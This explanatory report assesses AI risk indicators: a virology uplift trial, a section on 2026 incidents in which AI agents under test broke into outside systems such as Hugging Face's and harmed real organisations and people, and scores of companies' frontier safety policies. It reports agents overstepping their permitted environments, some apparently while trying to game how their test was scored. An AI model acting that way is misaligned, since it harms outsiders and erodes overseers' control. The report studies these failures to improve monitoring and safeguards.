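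The trial also did not measure how many people would try. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the number of people with access to the necessary skills is a main factor in the risk, and that publicly available models have raised the danger by orders of magnitude. The trial makes an increase that large unlikely for beginners, but the article's argument applies to anyone who works with viruses.

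The risk depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, the expected number rises to 0.014. If AI also encourages 100 people to try instead of ten, it rises to 0.14, fourteen times the original figure. The trial is weak evidence that AI could encourage more people to try, because a larger share of participants with AI than without it started the tasks.

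After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the time the respondents gave their first estimate, a model had already matched the virologists, which the experts in the earlier study had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups were different and the later question defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, but the comparison suggests that people don't necessarily raise their estimate when a condition they were asked to imagine comes true.

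The respondents did consider the trial a useful indicator. If a repeat found that 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They expected a much smaller change, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A new trial with current models would test this forecast. It would need several hundred participants or easier tasks to avoid having too few successes again.

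Defences matter as much here as they do for fraud. In the 2025 study, the experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% with two safeguards, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. The first is for AI companies to keep their best models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their refusals. The second is for firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Several AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would give beginners meaningful help. The trial's result does not show that this precaution was a mistake, because the interval still included a 2.6-fold improvement. But keeping models closed protects against misuse only until open-weight models catch up, while DNA screening works whichever model someone has used.

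### Agents that left their test environments

According to Computer Weekly, the second International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might. The report also warned that agents give people fewer chances to step in before something goes wrong. By the end of the summer, agents had acted outside their permitted environments at two leading companies and at the UK's AISI.

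| Organisation running the test | What its agents did | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into the systems of Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Breached three real organisations | From April 2026 |
| AISI | Took action against real people | Summer 2026 |

METR investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July and attributed them to misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

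The organisations could still stop their agents, so these incidents were much smaller than a lasting loss of control and don't refute the February assessment. But they show that agents can harm outsiders long before they could escape human control for good, so a reader who took "not yet capable" to mean that agents weren't a problem yet would have been badly prepared.

The organisations also learned of the problem late. OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Anthropic disclosed its cases about three months after the earliest one. A public count of such incidents would therefore have stayed at zero while they were happening.

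Much of the necessary knowledge was already public, including the faster trend in AISI's hacking tests. The closest warning came in June, when METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR later concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored. Cheating had looked like a problem for the accuracy of test results, but once agents could break into other computers, it became a security problem for everyone on the same network.

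None of the regular public series measured how often agents go beyond what they are allowed to do. Time horizons and hacking scores measure ability, and incident databases record only what has become public. In September, AISI compared how often OpenAI models carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This comparison could become a useful indicator if AISI repeats it for every new model, but it came after the real incidents.

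For this risk, the number of attempts depends on how many agents are running. If an agent leaves its permitted environment once in 10,000 runs, a laboratory with 100 runs a day can expect one case every 100 days, while a laboratory with 10,000 can expect one every day. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents is growing 4.6-fold a year. If the number of runs grew as fast, the rate per run would have to fall by 78% each year to keep the number of cases constant.

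This calculation treats the runs as independent, but the agents at OpenAI were not. If each of 1,200 agents had acted alone with a 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and the chance that 700 would join would have been practically zero. Copies of one model tend to react alike to the same situation, and they can communicate. Rare failures may therefore happen in large groups, so a low average rate is less reassuring than it seems.

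The tests also created part of the danger. To measure hacking realistically, testers give agents hacking tools and sometimes internet access, so more testing gives agents more chances to attack the wrong target. Better isolation makes such an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes the test less realistic.

### Risks that are not on companies' lists

AI companies' safety policies determine which dangers the companies look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and every company scored between 0% and 10% on commitments to search for unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 mention that testers who attack a model may discover new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but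 no company describes a process for finding them.

On most criteria, a company with a low score could improve by copying a competitor, but for unknown risks there is hardly anything to copy. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

Most of the companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger, chosen from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These categories exclude sexual deepfakes, partly by design, because the policies are meant for catastrophes. They do include agents that escape supervision. OpenAI's policy already covered models that replicate themselves or undermine safeguards, so the company had considered this kind of risk before the attack on Hugging Face. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature.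 The study found safeguards against loss of control vastly underdeveloped across the industry, with most companies describing research they hope to do.

OpenAI and Meta say they will track a risk only if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that it can be measured. This is sensible for a company that has to decide when a threshold has been crossed, but it favours dangers that already have a test, which new ones usually lack. None of the companies publishes estimates of how likely and how severe its listed risks are, so outsiders cannot use the policies to work out which risk has the largest expected harm.

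The scores cover only companies' written commitments, and a company may do more in private or less than it promises. The scores also predate the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. SaferAI, the group that carried out the study, had helped write G42's policy, which came third. Even so, no plausible change in the scoring would make a row of results between 0% and 10% good.

The law gives companies little reason to improve on this point. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy. A company that promises to search for unknown risks could therefore be fined for searching badly, and it can avoid such a fine by not making the promise.
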